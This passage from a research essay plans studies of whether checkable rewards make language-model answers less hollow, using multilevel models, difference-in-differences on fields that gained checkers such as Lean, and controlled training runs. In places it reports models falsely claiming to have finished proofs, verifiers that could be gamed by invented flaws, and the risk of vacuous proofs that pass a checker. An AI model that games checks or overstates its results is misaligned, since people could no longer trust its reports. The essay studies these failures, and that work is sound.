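These placements are guesses that a pilot study should test. A typical construction problem is to place 20 points on a 10-by-10 grid so that no three lie on a line. A program can check an answer instantly, but finding one may take a long search. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a task can have exactly one right output for every input and still be infeasible to compute.

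If verifiability is the main cause, answers about elections should be less hollow than answers about research ethics, even though experts disagree more about elections. If consensus is the main cause, answers about research ethics should be less hollow. The comparison needs more than one field of each kind, preferably two or three, because every field has other quirks. Self-help writing, for example, favours an encouraging tone whatever the quality of its advice.

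Each of the four causes also has to be scored independently of the others, or the exceptions will disappear from the data. A forum post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, describes giving one research task to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest models got nowhere near a right answer, so an automatic check would have had nothing to score. The task would have seemed unverifiable when it was only too hard for them. A rater who sees only failed attempts could make the same mistake.

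One precaution is to score each cause separately. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rated tasks in American jobs on how far each consists of doing work rather than judging it, and on how well AI could do the task. A model gave the two ratings in separate runs with separate instructions, so neither could influence the other. All four combinations of high and low scores occurred. The same should be possible for difficulty and verifiability. In the study by Lu and colleagues, verifiers were more accurate on easier tasks, but the sets of questions fell into two clusters, which suggests that some kinds of question are easier to verify than others of similar difficulty.

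### The multilevel model

Answers from the same field tend to resemble one another in ways that the four scores don't capture. A multilevel model allows for this by giving each field its own starting level:

hᵢⱼ = a + b₁Vᵢⱼ + b₂Dᵢⱼ + b₃Qᵢⱼ + b₄Cᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- hᵢⱼ is the hollowness of the answer to question i in field j, such as the percentage of its words that are in empty sentences.
- V, D, Q and C are the question's scores for verifiability, difficulty, data quality and consensus.
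- Each b is the change in hollowness when that score rises by one unit and the other three stay the same.
- a is the expected hollowness when all four scores are 0.
- uⱼ is how much hollower the whole field is than its scores predict, perhaps because its writers like grand phrases. It is the same for every question in the field.
- eᵢⱼ is whatever remains for the single question, such as an odd choice of words.

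If raters only label answers as hollow or not, the left side becomes the log-odds of a hollow answer, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability that an answer is hollow. This version has no separate e because p already accounts for chance.

The within-field correlation measures how much the questions in a field share:

within-field correlation = variance of u ÷ (variance of u + variance of e)

The intraclass correlation measures how alike questions from the same field are in the hollowness that the four scores don't explain. At 0, they are no more alike than questions from different fields. At 1, they all have the same unexplained hollowness, so a second question from the field adds no information.

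The model above uses one number, b₁, for two different comparisons. One is between checkable and uncheckable questions in the same field, and the other is between fields with many checkable questions and fields with few. It is better to estimate them separately by replacing b₁Vᵢⱼ with

w(Vᵢⱼ − V̄ⱼ) + gV̄ⱼ

where V̄ⱼ is the average verifiability of the field's questions. Here w is the effect within fields and g is the difference between fields. Anything that affects a whole field equally can distort g but not w, so w is usually the more trustworthy of the two. The other three scores should be split in the same way.

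Most studies will test several models on each question, and their answers aren't independent either. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families to see whether models fail more often on longer tasks. To account for this dependence, it averaged the eight results for each task and kept them together when resampling the data to estimate the margin of error. It compared tasks only within families, and success fell with task length in every family. The study measured length by a reference solution instead of by the number of steps the model took, because a failing model may repeat itself until it reaches the limit. For the same reason, a study of hollowness shouldn't measure difficulty by the length of the model's answer.

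### Why another field is worth more than another question

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study has 12 fields with 50 questions each, and that the within-field correlation is 0.2. For a cause that varies only between fields, the 600 questions are worth fewer independent ones:

effective number = total questions ÷ (1 + (questions per field − 1) × within-field correlation)

This gives 600 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 56. Other designs do better or worse:

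| Fields | Questions per field | Total questions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 56 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 58 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 111 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 214 |

Doubling the number of questions in each field adds almost no information, and even an unlimited number of questions from 12 fields would provide only as much as 60 independent questions. Information does double if researchers double the number of fields. Spreading the original 600 questions over 60 fields nearly quadruples it without adding answers to grade, although researchers would need to find experts in 60 fields.

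Twelve fields are also too few to estimate the error well. If all four causes vary only between fields, the regression estimates five numbers (a and the four b's) from 12 fields. That leaves seven degrees of freedom for the error, which makes the margins of error about 20% wider than in a large study.

The second problem is that the causes are correlated with one another. Suppose the other three causes explain 90% of the variation in verifiability. The standard error of its coefficient grows by a factor of

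1 ÷ √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.2

because only the remaining 10% of the variation can show what verifiability does when the others stay fixed. If the standard error would have been 3 points with unrelated causes, it becomes 9.5. The margin of error grows from about 6 points to about 19, so an effect of 10 points would be clear in the first case and indistinguishable from zero in the second. With the same kinds of fields, a study would need ten times as many to get back to 3 points.

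Varying verifiability within each field helps with both problems. Comparing checkable and uncheckable questions from the same field cancels out u, so all 600 questions count towards the comparison. Researchers can also choose the questions so that the causes overlap less. If the other three causes explained only half the variation in verifiability, the standard error would grow by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3.2. So a team with money to spend should first add fields, then include both kinds of question in each, and then add more questions. It can calculate the overlap between the causes before any model answers a question, and replace some fields if the overlap is too large.

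Splitting philosophy into 30 subfields would probably provide less information than sampling 30 separate fields. Ethics and political philosophy, for example, share journals, teachers and habits of writing, so the hollowness that the regression leaves unexplained is probably similar in both. The regression can include another u for each family of fields, but the number of families then limits the information in the same way.

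### Studies of quality across occupations

The closest studies compare occupations. They measure the quality of models' work rather than its hollowness, and neither of the two largest studies measures verifiability.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with 11,536 job tasks on which language models could plausibly save time, taken from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The April version reported about 17,000 ratings, and the July revision reports 60,845, covering 6,648 of the tasks and 41 models. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation each saw a realistic example of a task and rated five answers to it from 1 to 9. They were not told that models had written the answers. Sixty percent of answers scored 7 or more, which on this scale meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

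The study models success by the time that the task takes a person:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)

At the average success rate of 60%, a task ten times as long has a success rate about 6.6 points lower, which is a weak relationship. For software and research tasks, METR found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the gap, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs are open-ended. If so, verifiability changes how much difficulty matters. But the two studies also differ in their models, graders and subjects, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

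The slope also differs between job families, which is a reason to use a multilevel model that gives each field its own slope. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.93 for personal care from 485 ratings, far from the average of −0.31 across families. By July, with 1,770 ratings, the estimate was −0.39. A multilevel model makes such extreme estimates less likely because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of all fields. For illustration, if the true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.1 across families, the model would have estimated about −0.38 for personal care in April, when the standard error was 0.27. The close match with the July figure is partly luck, but a moderate estimate was more likely to be accurate than −0.93.

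Mertens and colleagues group the ratings by worker when they calculate standard errors. That is right for task length, which is the same for all five answers that a worker rated. But many workers share an occupation, so grouping by worker would make the standard errors too small in a study of an occupation's average verifiability. Such a study would have to group the ratings by occupation.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used fewer occupations but more demanding work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations, based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, other experts compared unlabelled work by models and professionals and judged which was better. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, winning or tying 47.6%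 of the time. Experts agreed with each other in 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with them in 66%.

This design is efficient because it covers many occupations with few tasks in each. If its within-field correlation were also 0.2, the 220 tasks would carry as much information as 122 independent ones, over twice as many as the invented study gets from 600. Experts also rated each task's difficulty and how long it takes, so a study of hollowness could reuse both measures. The comparisons are less useful because graders often considered style, format and aesthetics, so an elegant but empty report could beat a plain, useful one. The labels were hidden, but stylistic habits such as OpenAI models' frequent dashes may have revealed the author.

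Neither study's scores measure hollowness, because a definite but wrong answer can score low and a hollow answer to a request for an inspiring speech can score high. To measure it, someone would have to grade the same answers again for empty sentences.

### A study that scores verifiability

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, score verifiability for 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations, but they don't measure hollowness or how well models perform. They wanted to estimate which tasks developers could train models to do by reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash set aside tasks that need a body, such as laying stone, and then score the rest from 1 to 10 on eight traits, including how someone could verify the result, how easily a computer could simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives.

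The results confirm that correlated causes are a serious problem. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight traits. The paper's figures imply that this overlap would multiply the variance of a trait's coefficient by about 5 on average, roughly doubling its standard error. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because the model scored all eight traits in one request. A model that treats a task as suited to AI may give it high scores on every trait. Scoring the traits in separate runs would show how much of the overlap is real.

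The verifiability scale also partly measures consensus, because its lowest score is for work that "requires rare experts who disagree" and leaves nothing to inspect. If a regression included both this scale and a separate consensus score, their effects would be hard to separate. A better scale would measure only how easily and reliably someone could show an answer to be wrong.

Still, the study suggests fields to try. Power plant operators and railroad conductors do work that has verifiable outcomes but involves little writing, so researchers could ask for written explanations of, say, a drop in pressure. In contrast, models can save physicists, biochemists, editors and authors time, but these workers' output is hard to verify or simulate.

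No study yet seems to combine a verifiability score with a measure of hollowness. But Mertens and colleagues use tasks from O*NET, as do Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who have published their task-level data. Researchers could match the verifiability scores to the rated answers and see whether verifiability predicts success among tasks of equal length. That would be a fairly direct test of Karpathy's claim that verifiability is the most predictive feature. They could then grade a sample of the same answers for hollowness and see whether verifiability predicts that too.

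### Errors that more data won't fix

Noise in the scores for one cause can make another cause appear to have an effect. In this invented example, only difficulty causes hollowness, and each standard deviation of difficulty adds 10 points. Verifiability has no effect, but its correlation with difficulty is −0.8. The researchers measure verifiability perfectly. The reliability of their difficulty scores is the share of the variation in those scores that reflects real differences in difficulty.

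| Reliability of the difficulty scores | Reported effect of difficulty | Reported effect of verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +4.6 | −4.3 |
| 0.5 | +2.6 | −5.9 |

When the difficulty ratings have a reliability of 0.7, which is respectable for human ratings, verifiability appears to matter almost as much as difficulty. The regression can't fully hold difficulty fixed because the ratings measure it with error, and verifiability carries some of the information about difficulty that the ratings miss. Using a million questions would make the margin of error tiny but wouldn't correct the estimate.

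Researchers can reveal the problem by adding a little random noise to the difficulty scores, rerunning the regression, and repeating with more noise. If the effect of verifiability grows as the difficulty scores get worse, as it does from the second row to the third, some of the original effect was probably due to difficulty. They can extend the trend backwards to estimate the result with no noise. Mertens and colleagues ran a related check, because workers' estimates of task length are rough and rough estimates flatten a slope. They calculated how much noise it would take to turn METR's slope of −1.08 into their −0.27. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible, although noise could still explain part of the difference.

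Field averages can also mislead by showing a link between checkability and hollowness that doesn't exist within any field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of mathematics questions and 10% of philosophy questions are checkable. Models give hollow answers to 10% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the philosophy questions, whether or not the question is checkable. A regression on these averages would estimate that going from no checkable questions to all checkable ones lowers the rate of hollow answers by 25 percentage points.

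A difference between w and g can indicate this error. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the slope for task length is −0.24 after adjusting for the workers' age, education and so on, but −0.17 when the comparison is also within occupations. So nearly a third of the relationship may come from differences between occupations, though noise also flattens slopes more within an occupation, where task lengths vary less. The difference between w and g can also reflect a real effect that only g includes, since training on checkable questions might improve a model's answers to every question in the field. Following a field over time is a better way to test for that.

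The choice of fields can also create a correlation between averages. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an older one, which estimates whether language models could halve the time a task takes. Across occupations, the correlation was 0.91. When they left out physical tasks, which score low on both indices, it fell to 0.38. With a version of the older index based on human ratings, the same exclusion reduced the correlation from 0.85 to −0.10. A study of hollowness that included many fields in which models write almost nothing could produce a similarly high but irrelevant correlation.

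Averaging also makes a relationship look tighter. When Mertens and colleagues sorted tasks into ten groups by length, length explained 91% of the variation in the groups' success rates. For single ratings, a comparable statistic, which tends to be lower, was about 0.005, so a user can infer almost nothing from a task's length about whether a given answer will be good.

A coefficient shrinks whether researchers control for a mediator or a confound, so they can't tell from the regression which they have done.

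The last error is to choose the regression model after seeing the results. A researcher who studies verifiability can include or leave out each of the other three causes, which gives eight versions of the regression. With three thresholds for calling a text hollow and the option to drop one odd field, there are 48. If verifiability had no effect and the 48 results were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level would be 91%. The versions share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

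The choice of variables can be just as harmful. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models do worse on "messier" tasks, which have less structure. But METR chose its measures of messiness partly with the weaknesses of current models in mind, and messier tasks also tend to be longer. The finding may well be right, but it can't be tested independently on the same models.

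A result that depends on a lucky choice usually disappears in similar versions of the analysis, so a study should publish them all. Mertens and colleagues report slopes of −0.27, −0.26 and −0.21 for their three quality thresholds, which shows that their finding doesn't depend on the threshold. As a stronger precaution, researchers can use half the fields to settle on a regression model, record it publicly, and then run it once on the other half. They should assign whole fields to each half rather than split up a field's questions, because questions from the same field share quirks, and a model fitted to those quirks would pass the test too easily.

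## Using fields that became checkable

In a regression across fields, a long-standing difference between them, such as more frequent grand phrases in one field's writing, can look like an effect of verifiability. Researchers can remove such differences by following the same field over time. If a field gained a reliable check at a known date and developers began training models with it, the neglect version of the verifiability explanation predicts that hollowness then fell faster there than in similar fields without a check.

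### Difference-in-differences

Models improve every year, so hollowness might have fallen without the new check. The method called difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the change in a comparison field. In this invented example, one area of mathematics gained a checker and another did not:

| Share of hollow proofs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area that gained a checker | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
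| Area without one | 45% | 35% | −10 points |

estimated effect = (15 − 40) − (35 − 45) = −15 points

The estimate assumes that without the checker, the first area would also have improved by 10 points, from 40% to 30%. This assumption is called parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the assumption is untestable, as *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) points out. Researchers can only check whether the two areas moved together before the checker was introduced.

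Suppose that, in the three generations of models before the checker, 50%, 45% and 40% of proofs were hollow in the first area, and 55%, 50% and 45% in the second. Both areas improved by 5 points per generation, which makes the assumption more believable. If the first area had instead gone from 64% to 52% to 40%, it would already have been improving 7 points faster per generation than the second, and that could explain 7 of the 15 points.

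A small study would probably miss such a difference. With 200 proofs per area and generation, the margin of error on the difference between two trends is about 14 points. *An Effective Treatment Approach to Difference-in-Differences with General Treatment Patterns* (2022) warns that passing this kind of test doesn't establish parallel trends, and that such tests often have little power to detect violations.

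*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes a stricter test that requires researchers to show that any earlier difference in trends was negligible. When applied to data from a 2004 study, the test cast doubt on effects that might only reflect differences in trends too small for the usual tests to detect. In the invented example, ruling out a difference of more than 5 points would take over a thousand proofs per area and generation, or fewer if every model got the same problems.

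The two areas should also start at similar levels. A fall from 45% to 35% in one area can be measured as 10 points or as 22%. If the other area starts at 40%, the two measures give nearly the same prediction for it, 30% or 31%. If it starts at 12%, they give 2% or 9%, and the estimated effect would depend mostly on which measure the researchers chose.

Comparing one area that gained a checker with one that didn't isn't enough, because an unrelated event, such as an excellent new textbook, could have improved the first. With 19 comparison areas, researchers can calculate the effect 20 times, each time treating a different area as the one that gained the checker. If the areas are otherwise alike and the checker had no effect, the area that actually gained it has only a 5% chance of showing the largest fall in hollow output.

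Comparisons can also mislead when areas gained checkers at different dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker lowers hollowness by 10 points in its first two years and by another 10 in the next two. Area A got one in 2022 and area B in 2024. Between 2024 and 2026 both fall by 10 points, so comparing B with A would suggest that B's checker did nothing. Comparing B only with areas that still have no checker avoids this problem. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds that a common regression for staggered dates can make even the test of earlier trends misleading.

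### Areas of mathematics that entered Lean

Proof assistants provide the strictest checks. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Someone first has to define the objects in the proof. Contributors have added these definitions to Lean's main library, Mathlib, at different times for different areas of mathematics, and its public history records when. Researchers could therefore compare areas that were added early with areas that are still missing.

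Researchers should measure hollowness in ordinary-language proofs and explanations, because every line of a formal proof must be definite enough for Lean to check. The study would then test whether training on formal proofs improves the prose people read.

The most famous formalisations of 2026 are poor candidates for such a study. In August, a team of AI agents finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform, the agents took 11 days and wrote more than five times as much code as Mathlib contains. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had finished a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of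 finite symmetry. Scientific American describes the human proof as 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

In both cases the models were already skilled enough to produce the formal proof. Anthropic says the Fermat agents ran on a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The skill therefore came before the formalisation, whereas the design requires a check that comes before the skill and then changes later models. Models trained on these proofs would also have had only a few months to appear.

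It is also hard to say when either field became checkable. Lean can check an attempted proof once someone has written the statement in Lean, even if nobody knows a proof. The classification already had a Lean statement in 2019, when van Doorn presented one in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, using an axiom that let him omit the proofs. Fermat's theorem became checkable in stages. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that the new proof covers only prime exponents of 17 and above and relies on an earlier formalisation for the smaller ones.

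Less famous areas would work better, particularly those where people wrote the definitions before models could. Using the check would still take a lot of work in some of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform, gave models 41 statements from recent research papers to prove in Lean. The best model in May, GPT-5.5, proved 17%. Many of the problems involved mathematics that nobody had formalised, and a single problem could take thousands of lines. A model that nearly always fails gets almost no signal from a checkable reward, so researchers should record both when the check became available and how often models of the time could pass it.

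### From final answers to whole proofs

The second event is better documented. Developers used to reward models for the right final answer to a mathematics problem, and some now have another model grade the whole proof.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models trained largely on final answers on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for proofs. Each model attempted each problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded the attempts. The best model scored 30% and seven scored under 5%, although leading models matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number.

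Unlike human contestants, the models almost always claimed success. Some dismissed crucial steps as "trivial". This is close to hollow output, because the text sounds like a proof where the proof is missing. Most of the failures involved definite errors, though.

Some of the faults came from the old reward. It required a clearly marked final answer, so models learned to put one in a box. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number was a solution, but then wrongly boxed only the number 2.

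Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, replaced this reward. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed, and the team trained a verifier model to predict the scores. The verifier could have earned full marks by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing its flaw. To prevent this, the team trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The model that writes proofs then earned

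reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment

as long as it followed the required format. The proof score comes from the verifier. The second term rewards a model for admitting a gap in its own proof, which a final-answer reward doesn't do.

With heavy computation at test time, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward for one of the three models in their system. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded the same six problems more strictly, giving 7 points for a complete proof and nothing otherwise.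 Claude Fable 5 solved all six under that grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a score of 98% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USA olympiad.

Leading companies disclose little about their training, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 30% to 98% in about a year was due to the new reward. Final-answer questions can't serve as the comparison because the best models were already close to full marks on the standard competitions, which left little room for a parallel trend. The two olympiads also had different problems.

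The new check is also imperfect. Moshkov and colleagues scored their olympiad proofs with their own verifier and with a separate jury of models. Both gave about 32 points instead of the official 30, and the whole excess came from two problems to which the official graders had given one point each. A model trained against such a verifier could learn to write proofs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

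High proof scores don't guarantee honesty about false statements either, though a confident proof of a false statement is wrong rather than hollow. *Beyond Benchmarks* also asked models to prove research statements altered to make them false. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA olympiad but avoided claiming a proof of the false statements only 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% on the olympiad and avoided claiming a false proof 4.5% of the time.

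Researchers could still use this event to study hollowness. Many models from early 2025 have public weights, so anyone can run them again. A study could give these and later models the same new problems, then ask them for short essays on questions whose answers can't be checked. Raters would score both the solutions and the essays for hollowness. MathArena also publishes nearly all of its models' solutions, which would make a pilot study cheap.

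### Unit tests and the acceleration of 2024

Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. Programmers have used them for decades, so the relevant date is when AI developers began using them as a training reward. For most commercial models, outsiders can only guess that date. METR's comparison of tests with human review, described earlier, covered one model at one time, so it can't show a change.

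A good study would compare prose with prose, because comparing code with essays would mostly reveal differences between the two kinds of text. It could ask models released at different times to explain design choices in programming languages that have many test-based training tasks and in languages that have few. If rewarding working code makes the explanations less hollow, they should improve more for the languages with many such tasks.

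The closest existing evidence is about ability in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were Epoch's general capabilities index, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, a mathematics index, and the programming benchmark WeirdML.

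The first three had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines fitted them best overall, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. All three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that progress on less checkable tasks may not have accelerated.

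That fits the verifiability explanation, but the analysis didn't measure uncheckable work, so it has no comparison group whose change could be subtracted. Programs can also grade the tasks in WeirdML, yet progress on that benchmark didn't accelerate. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting. Perhaps automatic grading helps only when developers train models on similar tasks. However, Epoch had just a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

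### Formal philosophy

Parts of philosophy have also become checkable. In 2011, Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reported that an automated prover had reduced their version of Anselm's argument for God's existence to a single non-logical premise. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo later ran provers on Kurt Gödel's argument for the same conclusion. The provers verified the logic of a revised version by the logician Dana Scott and showed that the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript contradict one another.

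These results settle what follows from the premises, but whether God exists remains as uncheckable as before. Scott's version is valid, but it also implies that everything true is necessarily true, which a philosopher may take as a reason to reject a premise.

A newer system tries to check a whole debate. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, present LARA, a language in which an author declares claims, the support for each, and the objections to them. A program then labels each claim:

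| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Justified | At least one complete argument for it survives every declared objection |
| Defeated | It has complete arguments, but objections defeat them all |
| Contested | No argument for it wins, but at least one remains undecided |
| Gap | It has no complete argument |

One example is a debate about whether numbers exist. Some philosophers hold that numbers are particular sets, while others hold that a number is only a position in a structure. Each argument is an objection to the other, so the program labels both claims contested.

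Elsewhere in the debate, a fictionalist argues that mathematics can be useful without being literally true. An objector challenges the inference, and a reply defeats the objection, so the claim is labeled justified. When He and Liu delete the reply's attack on the objection, the label changes to defeated.

LARA could expose some hollow writing, because an author who tries to encode "obligation shows its true face" has to decide what it means. But it would be a weak reward on its own. Every premise in the example is an assumption or a view attributed to someone, and the program doesn't check whether the formal version matches the prose, so a model could get its claim labelled justified by assuming whatever it needed and leaving out the objections.

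Researchers can't yet use either kind of check for a before-and-after comparison, because few arguments have been formalised and there is no sign that any developer has rewarded a model for passing such a check. The formalised arguments could still serve as a control. If models' prose about ontological arguments has become less hollow than their prose about similar arguments that nobody has formalised, something other than checkable reward must be responsible, perhaps the clearer articles that formalisation produced.

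### Unused checks and new text

A check can exist for years before anyone trains a model on it, as in formal philosophy, so researchers should record both when the check appeared and when training on it began. If the neglect explanation is right, hollowness should stay on its earlier trend until training starts and then fall. If it falls as soon as the check appears, before training starts, the fall has another cause.

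For closed models, researchers can look for indirect signs that training with a checker has started, such as a sudden improvement in the model's use of the checker's notation. A checker that developers almost certainly haven't trained on is a useful contrast. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, built tests around a simple proof language that fits in a short prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on a well-known final-answer competition, scored 6% on one of their proof-writing tasks. OpenAI's o3, which had scored slightly lower than o4-mini in the competition, scored 22% on the same task. Success with a familiar kind of check therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to an unfamiliar one.

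A new checker also tends to bring new text, which could lower hollowness even if developers never used the checker as a reward. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, provide a way to estimate the two contributions. They first trained a small model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then rewarded it for proofs that a judge model graded highly:

| Score | Original model | After new proofs | After graded reward |
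|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench (proofs) | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

On the first benchmark, nearly all of the improvement came with the new text. On the second, the text accounted for 13.8 points and the reward for 11.6. Comparing only the original and finished models would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the checker. The split may depend on the order of training, since the reward was applied to a model already trained on the proofs.

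Scores can also rise while output becomes more hollow. Training on the new, good-quality proofs alone made the model better at proofs but also more likely to pad them. It often copied the surface form of a long proof, repeating itself or wandering until it ran out of space. Training with the reward shortened its output.

To test whether the check or the new text reduced hollowness, researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after the reward stage, provided both were trained on the new text. Where no checkpoints are public, they can look for fields that gained a lot of good text but no check, such as a subject with a new set of free textbooks. If hollowness fell as much there as in the fields that became checkable, the text is the likelier cause.

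### Chosen fields, spillovers and new generations

Developers don't choose at random which fields to make checkable. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant proposed the classification of finite simple groups as a standard challenge for AI because its arguments are "far more low level" than those for Fermat's theorem. If labs pick fields where models are already improving quickly, the models will keep improving there with or without a checker.

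The test of earlier trends detects some of this. Choosing the areas from a list made without current models in mind is a stronger precaution. Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalise, for example, is about 20 years old. But Fermat's theorem was the last on it to be formalised, so even with this list, the order of formalisation reflects how tractable each theorem was. Researchers should also ask experts to rate the areas' tractability using information that predates the checker, and compare only areas with similar ratings.

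Training in one field may also change performance in the comparison field. Qu and colleagues didn't train their model on questions that ask only for an answer, yet its score on them rose by 11.7 points in total. Someone who used those questions as the comparison for ProofBench would estimate the effect of training at 25.4 − 11.7 = 13.7 points, just over half of the actual improvement on ProofBench.

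Harmful spillovers make the estimate exaggerate the benefit of checkable reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checkable reward lowers hollowness in mathematics by 10 points and raises it in philosophy by 5. Subtracting the change in philosophy from the change in mathematics gives a 15-point fall. That single number hides the rise in philosophy, which is the evidence needed to tell the damage version of the verifiability explanation from the neglect version.

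To detect either kind of spillover, researchers can compare each field with its own earlier trend before subtracting one field's change from another's. They can also use several comparison fields at different distances from the trained one. If formal logic improves almost as much as mathematics, economics improves a little and literary criticism doesn't change, the training has probably spread to nearby fields. The most distant field then gives the least biased estimate, as long as its earlier trend was parallel to the trained field's.

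New model generations are harder to account for because they change many things at once. Around the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI found, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and got more computing time to answer. Difference-in-differences cancels out changes that help both fields equally. But extra computing time may help with a proof far more than with an essay, and the estimated effect of the checker would then wrongly include that benefit.

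Researchers can limit this by giving every model the same amount of time and the same surrounding software, and by repeating the study with extended reasoning switched off where possible. The software alone can change a model's score substantially. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 out of 42 with its provider's coding agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn. Researchers can also study several developers who adopted a check at different times. If hollow output falls in each developer's models soon after that developer adopts the check, an industry-wide change is a less likely explanation.

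### Proofs that pass but say little

A proof can pass a checker such as Lean and still be empty. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number both greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, since no such number exists. A formal statement can also differ from the theorem it is named after. A model rewarded only for passing the checker could learn to produce both kinds of hollow formal output.

Several checks can catch this. A program called Comparator confirms that a submitted proof establishes the original statement and not an altered one. To check the statement itself, an expert who hasn't seen the title can translate the formal version back into ordinary language, and someone else can compare the two. Researchers can also ask for an example that satisfies the theorem's conditions, which would immediately expose the claim about primes. To find trivial results, they can check which ones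 Lean's automatic tools prove in one step.

The Fermat proof passed the strictest of these checks. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, its statement matches the one in Mathlib, and Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator on it himself. Checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made Lean appear to accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. Running a formal proof through a second, independently written checker guards against most such bugs.

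Counting checked theorems would be a poor measure of substance. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting results in the Fermat code, but Buzzard thinks the work reveals a great deal about what machines can now formalise and essentially nothing new about mathematics, because it follows the published proof. A better test of whether models have become less hollow would be to ask them to explain the key idea of a checked proof and have raters score the explanation as they would an essay.

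## Training experiments that change the data or the reward alone

Even a careful before-and-after study leaves rival explanations open, because it depends on what developers chose to change. Researchers who train the models themselves can choose the text and reward for each one. They should test every combination of text and reward, because a reward may help only models already trained on good text.

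### Eight versions of one model

The experiment starts from one checkpoint of an open model and trains copies of it in two steps. In the first step, half the copies train on ordinary philosophy text, sampled at random from the web. The other half train on curated text, which experts have picked because it makes clear claims and supports them. The two collections have the same number of words and cover the same topics. In the second step, each copy gets one of four treatments:

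| Treatment | What happens in the second step |
|---|---|
| No reward | The model trains on text unrelated to philosophy |
| Random reward | The model answers questions, and a coin toss decides whether each answer scores 1 or 0 |
| Preference reward | The model answers the same questions, and a reward model predicts how much raters would like each answer |
| Checkable reward | The model answers the same questions, and a program scores each answer 1 or 0 |

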